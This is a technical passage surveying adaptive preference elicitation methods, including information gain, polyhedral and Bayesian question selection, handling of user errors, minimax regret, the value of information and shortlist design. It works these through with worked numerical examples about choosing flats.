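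A question's expected information gain can rise after a particular answer, even if it diminishes on average. In the earlier example, where the system was 90% sure that w was above 0.5, comparing A with C had an expected gain of 0.105 bits. After the surprising answer, asking the same question again would have an expected gain of 0.239 bits, assuming that the user's errors are independent. In *Adaptive Submodularity*, Golovin and Krause (2010) developed a theory for the stronger property that a question's expected benefit never rises, whatever the previous answers were.

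That theory gives a guarantee when answers are error-free. Suppose the true weights are one of n equally likely vectors and the system must find out which. Golovin and colleagues report that the myopic rule then needs, on average, at most ln n + 1 times as many questions as the best possible plan. For a thousand vectors, that factor is 7.9. The bound is loose, but no efficient algorithm can guarantee a substantially better factor unless P = NP.

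Errors can break the guarantee, especially when they are related to each other. Suppose that half of all users misread the instructions and reverse every answer. Asking a user to compare A with C then gives no information about w, since an answer of A could equally well mean that the user prefers C. A control question about a flat that is better on both criteria also gives no information about w. Together the two answers settle whether w is above 0.5, but a myopic rule that counts only information about w assigns no value to either question. Golovin and colleagues prove that, in the worst cases of this general kind, the myopic rule can need about n/log n times as many questions as the best plan.

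A different myopic rule for such cases links every two hypotheses that would lead to different decisions and weights each link by the product of the two hypotheses' probabilities. It then chooses the question expected to remove the most link weight. This rule always stays within a logarithmic factor of the best plan, although each hypothesis must then include a possible pattern of error as well as the utility weights.

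Chen, Hassani and colleagues (*Sequential Information Maximization*, 2015) prove guarantees for information gain when answers are noisy. The guarantees depend on a separability condition, roughly that the noise must not make different true answers look too much alike. They also give examples in which the condition fails and the myopic rule does not find the informative questions.

Pallone and colleagues also show that a system needs information about the user's weights to make good predictions. Suppose it must predict which of n options a user will choose. If the choice starts with an entropy of H bits and the system has gained I bits about the weights, its error rate is at least (H − I − 1) / log₂ n. With 16 equally likely options and 1 bit gained, it must be wrong at least half of the time. The bound does not show that information is sufficient for good predictions, and it places no limit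 on the error rate when there are only two options.

### Questions that take effort or go unanswered

So far every question has counted as equally demanding. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain, for instance for the time it takes to answer, and stop when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. The designer has to decide how many bits a minute of the user's time is worth, which is hard to judge because a bit has no fixed value to the user.

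They present a proof that this stopping rule is optimal, but it can stop too early if the system is free to decide after each answer whether to go on. Suppose, in the same 90% example, that A and C are the only flats and each question carries a penalty of 0.12 bits. The rule stops because the expected gain of 0.105 bits is below the penalty. The system could instead ask once, and ask again only after a surprising answer, which has a probability of 0.26. It would then gain 0.167 bits on average, which is more than the average total penalty of 0.151 bits.

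Burnat (2026), in *QUIVER*, divides the gain by the cost instead. The method chooses between ordinary comparisons and indifference adjustments, which ask how much one attribute would have to change for the user to like two options equally. An adjustment is worth asking for if

gain of adjustment / gain of comparison > cost of adjustment / cost of comparison.

Burnat cites a study of 83 roofing professionals in which adjustments took only about 15% more time and effort than comparisons. By this rule, an adjustment would need to be only about 15% more informative than a comparison to justify the extra effort. The answer to an adjustment can be any number, so the method sorts answers into 15 bins before computing the gain, to avoid overstating their precision. The binning also limits the gain from one adjustment to log₂ 15 ≈ 3.9 bits.

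Subtracting a time penalty from the expected information gain can lead to a different question than dividing the gain by the time. Suppose a comparison yields 0.5 bits in 10 seconds and an adjustment yields 0.9 bits in 20 seconds. With a penalty of 0.01 bits per second, subtraction gives 0.4 for the comparison and 0.7 for the adjustment, so the system chooses the adjustment. Division favours the comparison, with 0.05 bits per second against 0.045. Division makes more sense if the user has a fixed amount of time, because two comparisons would fit into the same 20 seconds. Unlike subtraction, though, it gives no reason to stop before the time runs out.

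Some users skip questions, so *Dynamic Question Design* multiplies each question's gain by the probability that people will answer it. The system learns this probability separately for each number of options, from the questions people have answered or skipped. If each estimate starts with the equivalent of one answered and one skipped question, and people then answer 8 of 10 comparisons but only 4 of 10 four-option questions, the estimates are 9/12 = 0.75 and 5/12 = 0.42. A comparison with a gain of 0.6 bits then has an effective gain of 0.45 bits, slightly more than the 0.42 bits of a four-option question with a gain of 1 bit.

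The method leaves the posterior unchanged when someone skips a question, which assumes that skipping is unrelated to their preferences. That seems doubtful when the options are similar, since people may skip because they hardly care which one they get. Bıyık and colleagues let users answer "about equal" instead, so the system can learn from their indifference.

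## Wrong answers, and how far the two frameworks coincide

If users never made mistakes, a feasible set and a probability distribution could represent the same belief after every answer. Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007) derived this result in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* to identify the polyhedral method's unstated assumptions.

### The same belief, but different recommendations

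Suppose the prior is uniform over all the weights that are possible at the start. An error-free answer has probability 1 for weights that agree with it and probability 0 for the rest. Bayes' rule therefore leaves the density level over the weights that agree and removes the others. After any number of answers, the posterior is uniform on the feasible set W:

p(w | answers) = 1 / vol(W) if w is in W, and 0 otherwise.

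The entropy of this posterior is log₂ vol(W). The comparison that halves the feasible set's volume is therefore the best question both for gaining information and for minimizing the expected remaining volume.

Minimizing the expected remaining volume and maximizing information gain can favor different questions when there are more than two options. Suppose one choice question would split the set into shares of 50%, 50% and 0%, and another into 68%, 16% and 16%. The first leaves slightly less volume on average, 0.500 of the original against 0.514, but the second yields more information, 1.22 bits against 1.

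When answers are error-free, information gain has no equivalent of post-choice symmetry, the polyhedral method's preference for cutting across the longest axis. Halving a long rectangle yields 1 bit whether the cut runs lengthwise or across.

The two frameworks differ most in what they recommend. Suppose we know from a user's answers that w is at most 0.75. With a uniform distribution from 0 to 0.75, the mean of w is 0.375, so a Bayesian system recommends flat C, which has an expected utility of 0.625, over flat B, which has 0.6. Minimax regret recommends B, because a user with w = 0.75 would lose 0.5 with C, while nobody can lose more than 0.4 with B. On average, users lose 0.097 with C and 0.122 with B.

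A designer can also combine one framework's belief with a recommendation rule close to the other's. Bourdache and colleagues update a distribution by Bayes' rule but recommend the option whose largest expected loss against any single rival is smallest. In this example that loss is 0.083 for C and 0.107 for B, so their rule selects C, as maximizing expected utility does.

### One wrong answer

Suppose a user with w = 0.45 should prefer C to A but says the opposite. The feasible set becomes 0.5 to 1, which no longer contains the user's weight. Suppose also that the designer can invent flats to test any value of w, and that the user makes no more mistakes. The set-based system keeps halving the remaining interval. A Bayesian system that allows for a 20% error rate instead asks about the median of its posterior, which is the most informative value to test under that model.

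| Answer | Set-based system tests | Feasible set afterwards | Bayesian system tests | Probability afterwards that w is below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (wrong) | 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.6875 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.5 to 0.625 | 0.570 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.5625 | 0.5 to 0.5625 | 0.488 | 0.80 |

The feasible set shrinks toward 0.5 but can never include weights below it. Toubia and colleagues describe the same effect in several dimensions, where the closest possible estimate lies on the boundary that the wrong answer created. The Bayesian system asks its second question at 0.6875 rather than 0.75 because it still assigns a probability of 0.2 to weights below 0.5. By its fourth question, it is testing weights in that range.

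The wrong answer also invalidates the regret guarantee. After it, the set-based system recommends A with a maximum regret of 0.1, but this user would lose 0.15. Later answers happen to correct the recommendation, though not the estimate of w. Once the set has shrunk to the range 0.5 to 0.625, minimax regret recommends B, the right flat. The Bayesian system also recommends A after the first answer, but returns to B one answer sooner than the set-based system.

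Such mistakes are probably common. Chen and Liu's figure of 75 to 85% consistency in repeated choices between gambles implies an error rate of about 8 to 15%, if errors are independent and equally likely each time. At that rate, the feasible set would contain the true weights for only about 20 to 43% of users after ten questions.

How much this matters depends on which answers are wrong. Under the logistic model with γ = 10, a user with w = 0.45 wrongly prefers A to C 27% of the time, but a user with w = 0.1 does so only 0.03% of the time. Errors under this model usually exclude the true weights by a small margin, but errors from inattention can happen on any question and may exclude them by a large margin.

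### Mixtures of polyhedra

Toubia and colleagues repaired the polyhedral method by adding a constant error rate. A user who errs on 20% of comparisons behaves like one who answers correctly 60% of the time and tosses a coin otherwise, so the posterior after one answer is a mixture of two uniform distributions. In the example, 60% of the probability is spread over 0.5 to 1, the range consistent with the answer, and 40% over 0 to 1, because a coin toss gives no information. Half of that 40% lies below 0.5, which gives the 0.2 in the table.

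Each further answer may also be sincere or not, so q answers produce 2^q polyhedra, one for each possible subset of sincere answers. The first two answers in the Bayesian column produce four polyhedra.

| Sincere answers | Range of w | Exact probability | Probability by the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.5 to 0.6875 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Only the first | 0.5 to 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Only the second | 0 to 0.6875 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
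| Neither | 0 to 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Exact probabilities require the volume of every polyhedron, which is slow to compute in many dimensions. Toubia and colleagues avoid this by assuming that each question divides every polyhedron equally among the possible answers. This assumption gives a probability of 0.25 that w is below 0.5, while the exact value is 0.32, so in this case the system's confidence in the first answer falls more slowly.

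The system then chooses questions much as the original method does. For the centre, it takes the weighted average of the centres of all the polyhedra. For the longest axis, it looks for the direction v that best lines up with the separate longest axes vₛ, by maximising

Σ πₛ (vₛ·v)², summing over the polyhedra s,

where πₛ is the probability of polyhedron s and v has length 1. The solution is an eigenvector, as in factor analysis.

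The main drawback is that the number of polyhedra doubles with each answer. Ten answers give 1,024 polyhedra and sixteen give 65,536, each with its own centre and axis. The software stores the results from earlier questions and processes the polyhedra in descending order of probability until it reaches its time limit, which was one second in the study with real respondents. A prior that reflects how important each feature is to the population needs its own set of 2^F polyhedra for F features. Combining the two sets for five features and ten questions would give up to 32,768 polyhedra, and Toubia and colleagues found the combination impractical for their data.

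The designer must also supply the error rate. The paper estimates it from a pretest, by simulating choices with logistic errors and averaging the probability that a respondent picks the best option. The exact rate seems not to matter much. In the paper's simulations, accuracy was nearly flat over a wide range of rates and fell only when the assumed answers were almost random or almost free of error.

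### Sets that tolerate mistakes

Other repairs keep a set but stop treating every answer as certain. Bertsimas and O'Hair (2013) allow up to a fixed share of the answers to be the reverse of what the user prefers. In Sauré and Vielma's account of the method, a weight vector stays in the set if it fits all the answers after at most that share of them are reversed.

Suppose the allowed share is one third, and the answers are those of the set-based system above. After two answers, the method cannot reverse any of them, because a third of two is less than one, and the set is 0.5 to 0.75. After the third answer, it can reverse one. Reversing the first answer brings back 0 to 0.5, and reversing the third brings back 0.625 to 0.75. The set is now 0 to 0.75 and contains the true weight again.

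In recovering this way, the method loses one of the main attractions of minimax regret. The third answer enlarged the set, and minimax regret rose from 0.1 to 0.4. The new bound holds for this user, which the old one did not, but only while the share of wrong answers stays within the allowance. Setting the allowance to the average error rate does not ensure this, because a user who errs 20% of the time has a 0.32 probability of making more than two mistakes in ten answers.

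The set is also harder to compute with, because it is a union of polyhedra, one for each pattern of reversals, and selecting which answers to reverse requires integer variables. Bertsimas and O'Hair choose questions by choice balance alone. They check the candidates one by one and ask the question whose boundary passes closest to a generalised centre of the set.

Abernethy, Evgeniou and colleagues (2008), in *Eliciting Consumer Preferences Using Robust Adaptive Choice Questionnaires*, use regularised estimation, a technique from statistical learning. In general, such an estimate minimises

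misfit to the answers + λ × (squared length of w).

A wrong answer adds to the misfit of the true weights but does not exclude them. The second term keeps a few answers from moving the estimate far. If λ is too small, the estimate fits the user's mistakes, and if it is too large, the estimate hardly responds to the user's answers. Sauré and Vielma point out that λ can be hard to tune when each person's weights have to be estimated separately. A Bayesian can interpret the squared term as a normal prior, but then has to specify the prior's variance and the amount of noise, and usually has to compute difficult integrals.

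Two recent methods also drop the requirement that every answer must fit. Chen and Liu look for the single utility-of-money curve and the error size that together make the observed choices most probable. They keep restrictions familiar from set-based work, such as that more money is never worse and that the user is risk-averse. *Robust framework for the joint learning of consumer preferences and market segmentation* (2025) weights past choices by their relevance, so that inconsistent ones can count for less.

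### Degrees of possibility

In *Possibilistic Preference Elicitation by Minimax Regret*, Adam and Destercke (2021) aim to keep the guarantees of minimax regret without assuming perfect answers. Their method gives each weight vector a degree of possibility between 0 and 1. If an answer has a confidence of 0.7, the weight vectors that agree with it keep a degree of 1 and the others get 0.3. The user can state the confidence, or the designer can fix it. One way to combine several answers is to multiply the degrees.

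Regret then becomes an average over nested sets. After the user prefers A to C with a confidence of 0.7, the weights from 0.5 to 1 have degree 1, and all weights from 0 to 1 have a degree of at least 0.3. The extended regret of an option is

0.7 × (its maximum regret over 0.5 to 1) + 0.3 × (its maximum regret over 0 to 1).

This is 0.37 for A and 0.40 for B, so the system still recommends A, but 0.37 is a much more cautious figure than the ordinary bound of 0.1. The user with w = 0.45 loses 0.15, which is more than 0.1 but less than 0.37.

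Adam and Destercke prove that the extended regret never rises as long as some weight vector fits all the answers, and that it is never lower than the ordinary minimax regret for the same answers. Neither result limits the loss of a user who has made a serious mistake. Someone with w = 0.1 who gave the same wrong answer would lose 0.8 with A, more than twice the extended regret. Adam and Destercke acknowledge that the firm guarantee still requires correct answers.

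A more distinctive benefit is that the system can detect contradictions. Suppose a tenant judges every flat by its worse score, and a new flat scores 0.45 on both criteria. The tenant prefers it to both A and C. With linear utility, the first preference requires w < 0.45 and the second requires w > 0.55. If each answer has a confidence of 0.7, no weight has a degree of possibility above 0.3. This maximum is 0.7 short of full possibility, and that shortfall measures the inconsistency. The inconsistency could come from a wrong answer or, as here, from a utility formula that does not suit the user.

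Adam and Destercke argue that Bayesian methods hide such conflicts, because rescaling makes the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the answers were. This is true of the posterior, but a Bayesian system can also record how improbable the answers were before it rescales. The possibilistic measure is simpler to read. With either method, the designer still has to decide how to handle a contradiction. In their main test of wrong answers, Adam and Destercke stopped the questioning when one appeared.

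Their method must compute regret over every region that the answers cut the set into. With few attributes, the number of regions grows much more slowly than 2^q. Ten cuts divide an interval into at most 11 pieces and a triangle into at most 56, but with a dozen attributes they can produce all 1,024.

### The ellipsoidal method

Moment matching in Sauré and Vielma's ellipsoidal method avoids the growing collection of pieces, because the system stores only a mean and a covariance matrix, however many questions it has asked. The method is named after the ellipsoid around the mean that contains, say, 90% of the probability. An answer shifts this ellipsoid towards the weights that agree with the answer and flattens it along one direction, without cutting any of it off.

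Let D = w·(x − y) again be the difference in utility between the two options, with mean m and standard deviation s before the answer, in units that make γ = 1 in the logistic model. Let r be the variance of D after the answer, which takes only one-dimensional integrals to find, divided by its variance before. The covariance of any two weights then becomes

Cov(wᵢ, wⱼ) − (1 − r) × Cov(wᵢ, D) × Cov(wⱼ, D) / s².

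The same wrong answer does less damage in the Bayesian framework. Suppose the system's initial belief about w is normal with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.3, and the logistic model has γ = 10. After the user wrongly prefers A to C, the mean is 0.73 and the standard deviation is 0.19. The true value of 0.45 is about 1.4 standard deviations from the mean, close enough for later answers to correct the belief.

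Sauré and Vielma choose the question with the lowest expected D-error. Since an answer narrows the distribution only along the direction of D, it multiplies the determinant of the covariance matrix by r. If D-error is the d-th root of the determinant, then

expected D-error = current D-error × Σ P(a) rₐ^(1/d), summing over the two answers a.

Both P(a) and rₐ depend only on m, the expected utility gap between the options, and s, the system's uncertainty about that gap. These two numbers are therefore enough to score a question, however many attributes there are. Three possible questions illustrate how m and s together affect the score. D-error here is the square root of the determinant, and the entropy is that of the normal approximation.

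| Expected gap m | Standard deviation s | Probability of the likelier answer | Expected D-error, as a share of the current one | Expected fall in entropy, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.135 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.398 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.465 |

For a given s, the best question has m = 0, which is choice balance. For a given m, the best question has the largest s. Among questions of equal length that cut through the centre, s is largest when the cut is perpendicular to the ellipsoid's longest axis, which is post-choice symmetry. Toubia, Hauser and Simester had proposed both guidelines without saying how to trade one off against the other, which the formula determines. In the table, for example, the second question is less balanced than the first but clearly better.

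It also explains why post-choice symmetry had no value in the error-free case. Without errors, a cut through the centre of a normal distribution leaves r = 0.363 whatever its direction. With logistic errors, a cut across the long axis is better because the options differ more in utility for most possible users, which makes users' answers more reliable.

To find the best question, the system could score every pair of products. With 12 features that are each present or absent, there are about 8.4 million pairs. Sauré and Vielma instead calculate the expected D-error at the points of an 8-by-8 grid of values of m and s, join the points with flat pieces, and give the result to software for integer programming. It took 0.19 to 0.29 seconds per question on average. There is also a version without integrals, which multiplies the determinant by

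1 / (1 + s² / (2 + 2 cosh m)).

It overstates how much a question achieves, but in their tests the resulting questionnaires performed almost identically.

The method needs a normal prior, which designers may have to estimate from a first round of respondents. Questions with k options require integrals in k − 1 dimensions, so the method slows down as k grows. Sauré and Vielma acknowledge that the normal approximation can fit poorly when users never make mistakes. After an error-free answer that cuts the distribution through its centre, the approximation puts 9% of the probability on the rejected side, where the true posterior has none.

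### D-error and entropy

A normal distribution over n weights with covariance matrix Σ has an entropy of

½ log₂((2πe)ⁿ det Σ).

Entropy and D-error are therefore both increasing functions of the same determinant, so they rank any two normal distributions the same way by uncertainty. They can still rank questions differently, because the system must average over answers it has not yet received. Expected information gain averages the logarithm of the determinant, while expected D-error averages a root of it. With the logarithm, an unlikely answer that would drastically reduce the determinant counts for more.

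Suppose one question would multiply the determinant by 0.53 whatever the answer, and another would multiply it by 0.63 with probability 0.84 and by 0.20 with probability 0.16. If D-error is the square root of the determinant, the first question is better, because it leaves 0.728 of the current D-error on average, against 0.738 for the second. The second question is better by entropy, with an expected fall of 0.466 bits against 0.458. D-error is more usually defined as the n-th root for n weights, and high roots behave much like logarithms. With 12 weights, the second question is better by D-error too, by a very small margin.

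Sauré and Vielma prove that the expected entropy of the normal approximation also depends only on m and s, so a designer could use it in the same software. Not every measure of uncertainty depends only on m and s. The sum of the variances of the weights, for instance, depends on how strongly each weight is correlated with D, which m and s do not determine.

Replacing the true posterior with a normal distribution slightly overstates its entropy, because a normal distribution has the highest entropy possible for a given covariance matrix. The user's answer therefore looks less informative than it was. The exact information gains for the three questions in the table are 0.135, 0.413 and 0.480 bits, close to the approximate figures and in the same order. The gap is widest when users never err. In that case a perfectly balanced comparison yields 1 bit, but the normal approximation gives only 0.73.

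## Learning the weights versus improving the recommendation

Suppose that a user whose answers are error-free has preferred flat A to flat C. If every w was equally likely at first, w is now equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1, and the system recommends A. Comparing A with B would yield another 0.722 bits, but it would hardly improve the recommendation. The user prefers B with probability 0.2, and B is then better than A by only 0.05 on average, so the answer would raise expected utility by 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. The first comparison raised it by 0.15. The second question is worth almost three quarters as much as the first in bits, but only a fifteenth as much to someone who just wants a good flat.

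### Expected value of information

The expected value of information measures what a question does for the recommendation. It is the expected utility of the best recommendation after the answer, minus the expected utility of the best recommendation now:

EVOI(q) = Σ P(a | q) × max over x of E[u(x; w) | q, a] − max over x of E[u(x; w)], summing over the possible answers a.

Before asking any questions, the system would recommend B, which has an expected utility of 0.6. If it asks the user to compare A with C, the preferred flat has an expected utility of 0.75 whichever it is, so the question is worth 0.15. If it asks the user to compare A with B, the user prefers A with probability 0.4, and A then has an expected utility of 0.8. If the user prefers B, the system recommends C, which then has an expected utility of 0.7. The average is 0.74, so this question is worth 0.14. Knowing w exactly would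 be worth 0.16, the expected loss from recommending B, so comparing A with C gains nearly as much as any number of questions could.

The value is never negative, because the system could always ignore the answer. It is zero if no answer would change the recommendation. Because it is in units of utility, the designer can compare it with the utility the user loses by answering. If each question lowers the user's utility by 0.05, the system should ask about A versus C and then stop, since the next question is worth only 0.01.

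### The algorithm of Chajewska, Koller and Parr

The prenatal-testing system of Chajewska and colleagues chose its questions by this rule. It had to recommend a strategy, meaning which test to have, if any, and what to do after each result. Its questions were standard gambles. If the gamble gives the best outcome with probability s and the worst otherwise, a user who prefers the sure outcome values it at more than s, on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. The number s is the split point, and the system goes round the following loop:

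1. Replace the utility of each outcome by its mean, and find the strategy with the highest expected utility.
2. Estimate the expected loss of that strategy. If it is below the threshold, recommend the strategy and stop.
3. Otherwise, compute the expected value of information for each outcome and each useful split point, and ask the question with the highest value.
4. Remove the utility functions that disagree with the answer, rescale the distribution, and return to step 1.

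A traditional interview repeats the gamble for one outcome, changing the probabilities until the user is indifferent. This system can ask about a different outcome each time and never needs to find the exact point of indifference.

Although s can be any number from 0 to 1, step 3 is feasible because Chajewska and colleagues prove that only a few split points can be the best. The expected utility of a strategy is a linear function of the utility of any one outcome, so each strategy's graph is a straight line. A strategy is viable if it is the best one at some value of that utility. The best split point is always a value at which two viable strategies are equally good.

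The flats example shows why. Here w is the unknown utility and the flats are the strategies. Suppose the system asks whether w is above 0.55, and would recommend A after a yes and C after a no. Users with w between 0.5 and 0.55 would get C, although A is better for them. Moving the split point to 0.5, where A and C are equally good, gives these users A and changes nothing for anyone else. Reconsidering the recommendation after each answer can then raise expected utility further, but can't lower it. So the only split points worth testing are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, where two of the three flats tie. Their expected utilities are 0.74, 0.75 and 0.74. The best split point is 0.5, where A and C tie but B is better than both, so testing only the points where the best flat changes would miss it.

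With n viable strategies, about n² pairs could tie, but at most 2n − 1 split points need testing. This is because, as the split point rises, each strategy can become the best recommendation only once after a "no" answer and only once after a "yes". Chajewska and colleagues also prove that a decision tree has at most as many viable strategies as nodes, whereas the number of possible strategies grows exponentially with the size of the tree.

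These arguments assume at first that the utilities of different outcomes are independent, which is doubtful when several outcomes involve the same diagnosis. They still work if the utilities are correlated and follow a multivariate normal distribution, because learning one utility then shifts the means of the others linearly. The distribution is no longer normal once the user has answered a question, so the program uses a normal approximation to choose the next question but the correct distribution to decide whether to stop.

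The questions were also fairly easy. People find standard gambles hardest near the point of indifference, and most of these questions were some way from it. On average, the split point differed from the woman's own utility for the outcome by 0.41 on the first question and by 0.21 over twenty questions.

### Planning several questions ahead

The rule of Chajewska and colleagues is myopic, and Boutilier gives an example in which a system following it asks no questions when it should ask two or three. The example has six outcomes arranged in a circle. The user values two neighbouring outcomes at 0.9 to 1 and the other four at 0 to 0.1, and each of the six neighbouring pairs is equally likely to be the highly valued one. For each pair, the system can choose a gamble that gives either outcome with equal probability. It can also choose to guarantee a seventh outcome, which the user values at 0.7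 to 0.8.

Before any questions, the safe outcome is worth 0.75 on average and each gamble only 0.35. If the system asks whether the user values the sixth outcome highly and the user says yes, two pairs remain possible and the best gamble is worth 0.725, still less than 0.75. No single answer can change the recommendation, so each question has a value of zero by itself. But two or three answers identify the pair, and the right gamble is worth 0.95. Even after subtracting 0.02 per question, asking the questions and then recommending that gamble is better than the safe outcome by almost 0.15 on average.

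Boutilier's 2002 model accounts for such plans. At each step, the system either makes a final decision d or pays for another question. The value of having a belief P is

V(P) = max { max over d of EU(d, P), max over q of [ −c(q) + δ Σ P(a | q, P) V(Pₐ) ] }.

Here EU(d, P) is the expected utility of decision d, c(q) is the cost of the question, Pₐ is the belief after answer a, and δ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count slightly less. The formula already accounts for the value of information, because V(Pₐ) includes whatever the system could gain from later questions.

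The equation can rarely be solved. Standard methods for such problems assume a finite number of hidden states and actions. Here the hidden state is a utility function, which can vary continuously, and so can the probabilities in the gambles. V is also defined over every possible distribution over utility functions and has no simple formula.

Boutilier therefore fitted an approximation to V in advance, so that the system could respond in hundredths of a second during questioning. For a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, the fitting took over three hours on a computer of the time. With 20 outcomes and 30 decisions, the reported time per step implies about 38 hours. The approximation was off by only about 2.5% on average in the smaller problem, but the system often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions. Eighteen years later, Viappiani and Boutilier still considered the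 sequential model impractical for all but trivial problems, and most systems look only one question ahead.

### Two flats and two questions

Information gain and the value of information can favour different questions even in a problem with two options. Suppose the only flats are A, whose utility is w, and a new flat D, which is worth 0.8 to everyone. Every w from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and answers are error-free. The system would recommend D, since A is worth 0.5 on average. D is also the minimax-regret choice, with a maximum regret of 0.2. The system can ask whether w is above 0.5 or whether it is above 0.8.

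| Question | Information gain | Expected share of the range left | Rise in expected utility | Worst-case regret left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is w above 0.5? | 1 bit | 0.50 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Is w above 0.8? | 0.722 bits | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0 |

Halving the range does not improve the recommendation. If w is above 0.5, its mean is 0.75, so D is still better on average, and the user could still lose 0.2 by taking it. The other question shows whether A or D is better. With probability 0.2 the answer is yes and the system switches to A, which is then worth 0.9 on average.

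A Bayesian system that maximises information gain and a set-based system that shrinks the feasible set both ask about 0.5. A Bayesian system that maximises the value of information and a set-based system that minimises worst-case regret both ask about 0.8. In this example, the question depends on the system's aim, not on whether it keeps a set or a distribution.

The example was designed to produce this split between the rules. With flats A, B and C, all four rules compare A with C. Trying to learn the weights instead of improving the recommendation also doesn't always add many questions. If the system keeps halving the range until it can identify the better of A and D, it needs two questions on average instead of one. The difference can be greater with many attributes, because most ways of halving the feasible set may then have little to do with the choice.

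### A good shortlist is a good question

Many shopping sites show several products at once. The user can buy one, or click on one to see more like it, so the display is both a recommendation and a question. These two purposes need not conflict, even though a recommendation should rely on what the system has already learned and a question should explore what is still uncertain. The theorem that Viappiani and Boutilier prove for regret also holds in the Bayesian framework: if answers are error-free and the system looks one question ahead, the best set of k options to recommend is also an optimal choice question with k options.

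The Bayesian version judges a shortlist S by its expected utility,

E[max over x in S of u(x; w)],

and judges a question by the expected utility of the system's recommendation after the answer. The proof has the same two steps as the one for regret, with expected utility in place of maximum regret. A set is worth at least as much as a question as it is as a shortlist, and the recommendations that would follow the answers to any question form a shortlist worth at least as much as that question.

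The three flats confirm both versions.

| Pair | Expected utility as a shortlist | Expected utility after asking | Maximum regret as a shortlist | Worst-case regret after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A and B | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| B and C | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Flat B is the best single recommendation, but it does not belong on the best shortlist of two. The contrast is sharper in Viappiani and Boutilier's five-option example. There, the option that minimises maximum regret is not the best one for any user, and every pair that includes it is a poor shortlist. The two options in the best pair would have maximum regrets of 0.65 and 0.75 if recommended alone, but together they have a maximum regret of 0.07.

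For the same reason, the k options with the highest expected utility can make a bad shortlist. If the landlord also lists flat B′, the near copy of B, then B and B′ have the highest expected utilities, 0.6 each. Together they are worth 0.605, while A and C together are worth 0.75. A good shortlist is diverse in the sense that it has something for each kind of user the system considers likely, whether or not the products look different.

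The converse of the theorem is false. In the five-option example, another pair is an equally good question, but its maximum regret as a shortlist is 0.1 rather than 0.07.

Polyhedral methods often use questions about products that nobody sells. The second step of the theorem's proof implies that such invented options are never necessary for improving the recommendation with one error-free answer. That step applies to any question with two answers, so no yes-or-no question can beat the best comparison of two available options. With flats A and D, the only available comparison tests whether w is above 0.8, which is the useful question. The designer would have to invent a flat to test whether w is above 0.5.

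### When users make mistakes

With a constant error rate, the theorem instead covers sets of at most k options, because a user may pick a bad option by mistake, which can make a longer list worse than a shorter one. Suppose the user errs 10% of the time in choosing between A and D. The pair is worth 0.786 as a shortlist, less than the 0.8 of D alone. Asking the user to compare them doesn't help either, because even if the user says A, the mean of w rises only to 0.746 and the system still recommends D. The best set of at most two options is D alone, and it is best to ask no question.

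That comparison has an expected information gain of 0.358 bits. It would also become useful if the system could ask it twice and the user's errors were independent. After two answers in favour of A, the mean of w would be 0.876 and the system would switch its recommendation. The two questions together are worth 0.013, although the first alone is worth nothing, which makes this the smallest case of Boutilier's problem.

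Under the logistic model, the theorem holds only approximately. If two options differ in utility by z, the expected loss from picking the worse one by mistake is

z / (1 + e^(γz)).

This loss is small when z is small, because the mistake hardly matters, and when z is large, because the user seldom makes it. Its maximum is 0.279/γ, at z = 1.279/γ, where the user errs about 22% of the time. This limit applies whatever the user's weights are, so logistic errors cannot lower the value of a two-option shortlist by more than 0.279/γ. With three options, the limit is 0.463/γ.

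It follows that the best shortlist for an error-free user is nearly the best question for a logistic one. Its value as a question is within the same limit of the best possible. Viappiani and Boutilier note that, for two options, this limit equals a difference in utility so small that the logistic user would choose the worse option 43% of the time.

With γ = 10, the limit is 0.028. The actual effect on the flats is smaller, since comparing A with C leads to an expected utility of 0.742 instead of 0.75. This is still the best comparison, as the other two each lead to 0.710. For a careless user with γ = 1, the limit is 0.279, which is more than the 0.16 the system could gain by learning w exactly, so the guarantee is of little use.

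### How much of the information matters

The usual criticism of information gain is that much of the information gained doesn't affect the decision. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, write that often only a small amount of it is relevant to the decision. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, give the example of a recruiter who could ask whether a candidate would relocate or whether the candidate prefers coffee to tea. Either answer can provide one bit, but the answer about relocation is much more useful to the recruiter.

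Information gain measures information about whatever unknown the designer specifies. In an example from Choudhury and colleagues, a system that learns people's taste in films gains no information by asking about ice cream. The recruiter's problem with coffee arises only if the designer has included taste in drinks among the things to be learned.

The criticism is stronger when some of the weights cannot affect the recommendation. Suppose some tenants care about having a garden, but none of the available flats has one. A system that can ask about hypothetical flats gains as much information by halving the range of the garden weight as by halving the range of the commuting weight, but only the second can help it choose a flat. Asking only about available flats avoids this waste, since they all have the same garden score. The system may still ask for fine distinctions between flats that have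 no chance of being the best.

A designer can also measure information about which option is best instead of information about the weights. With flats A and D, asking whether w is above 0.8 then yields 0.722 bits and asking whether it is above 0.5 yields only 0.236, so the system would choose the useful question. This measure also works in Boutilier's example, where every question has an expected value of zero. Asking about the sixth outcome yields 0.918 bits about which gamble is best, so the system would start asking. Measuring information about all the utilities would work less well, because asking whether the safe outcome is worth more than 0.75 yields a full bit but is useless. The drawback of measuring information about the best option is that near ties count as much as important choices. If B and B′ were the only flats, comparing them would yield 1 bit but raise expected utility by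 only 0.005.

Information gain also often takes less computation, as Vendrov and colleagues acknowledge. Computing a question's value directly requires finding the best of all N options after each possible answer. With M sampled weight vectors and k options per question, this takes time proportional to N × M × k² per question. If N and M are both 1,000 and k is 2, that is about 4 million operations per question and 2 trillion for all possible questions. Information gain requires about half a billion answer probabilities for the same set of questions.

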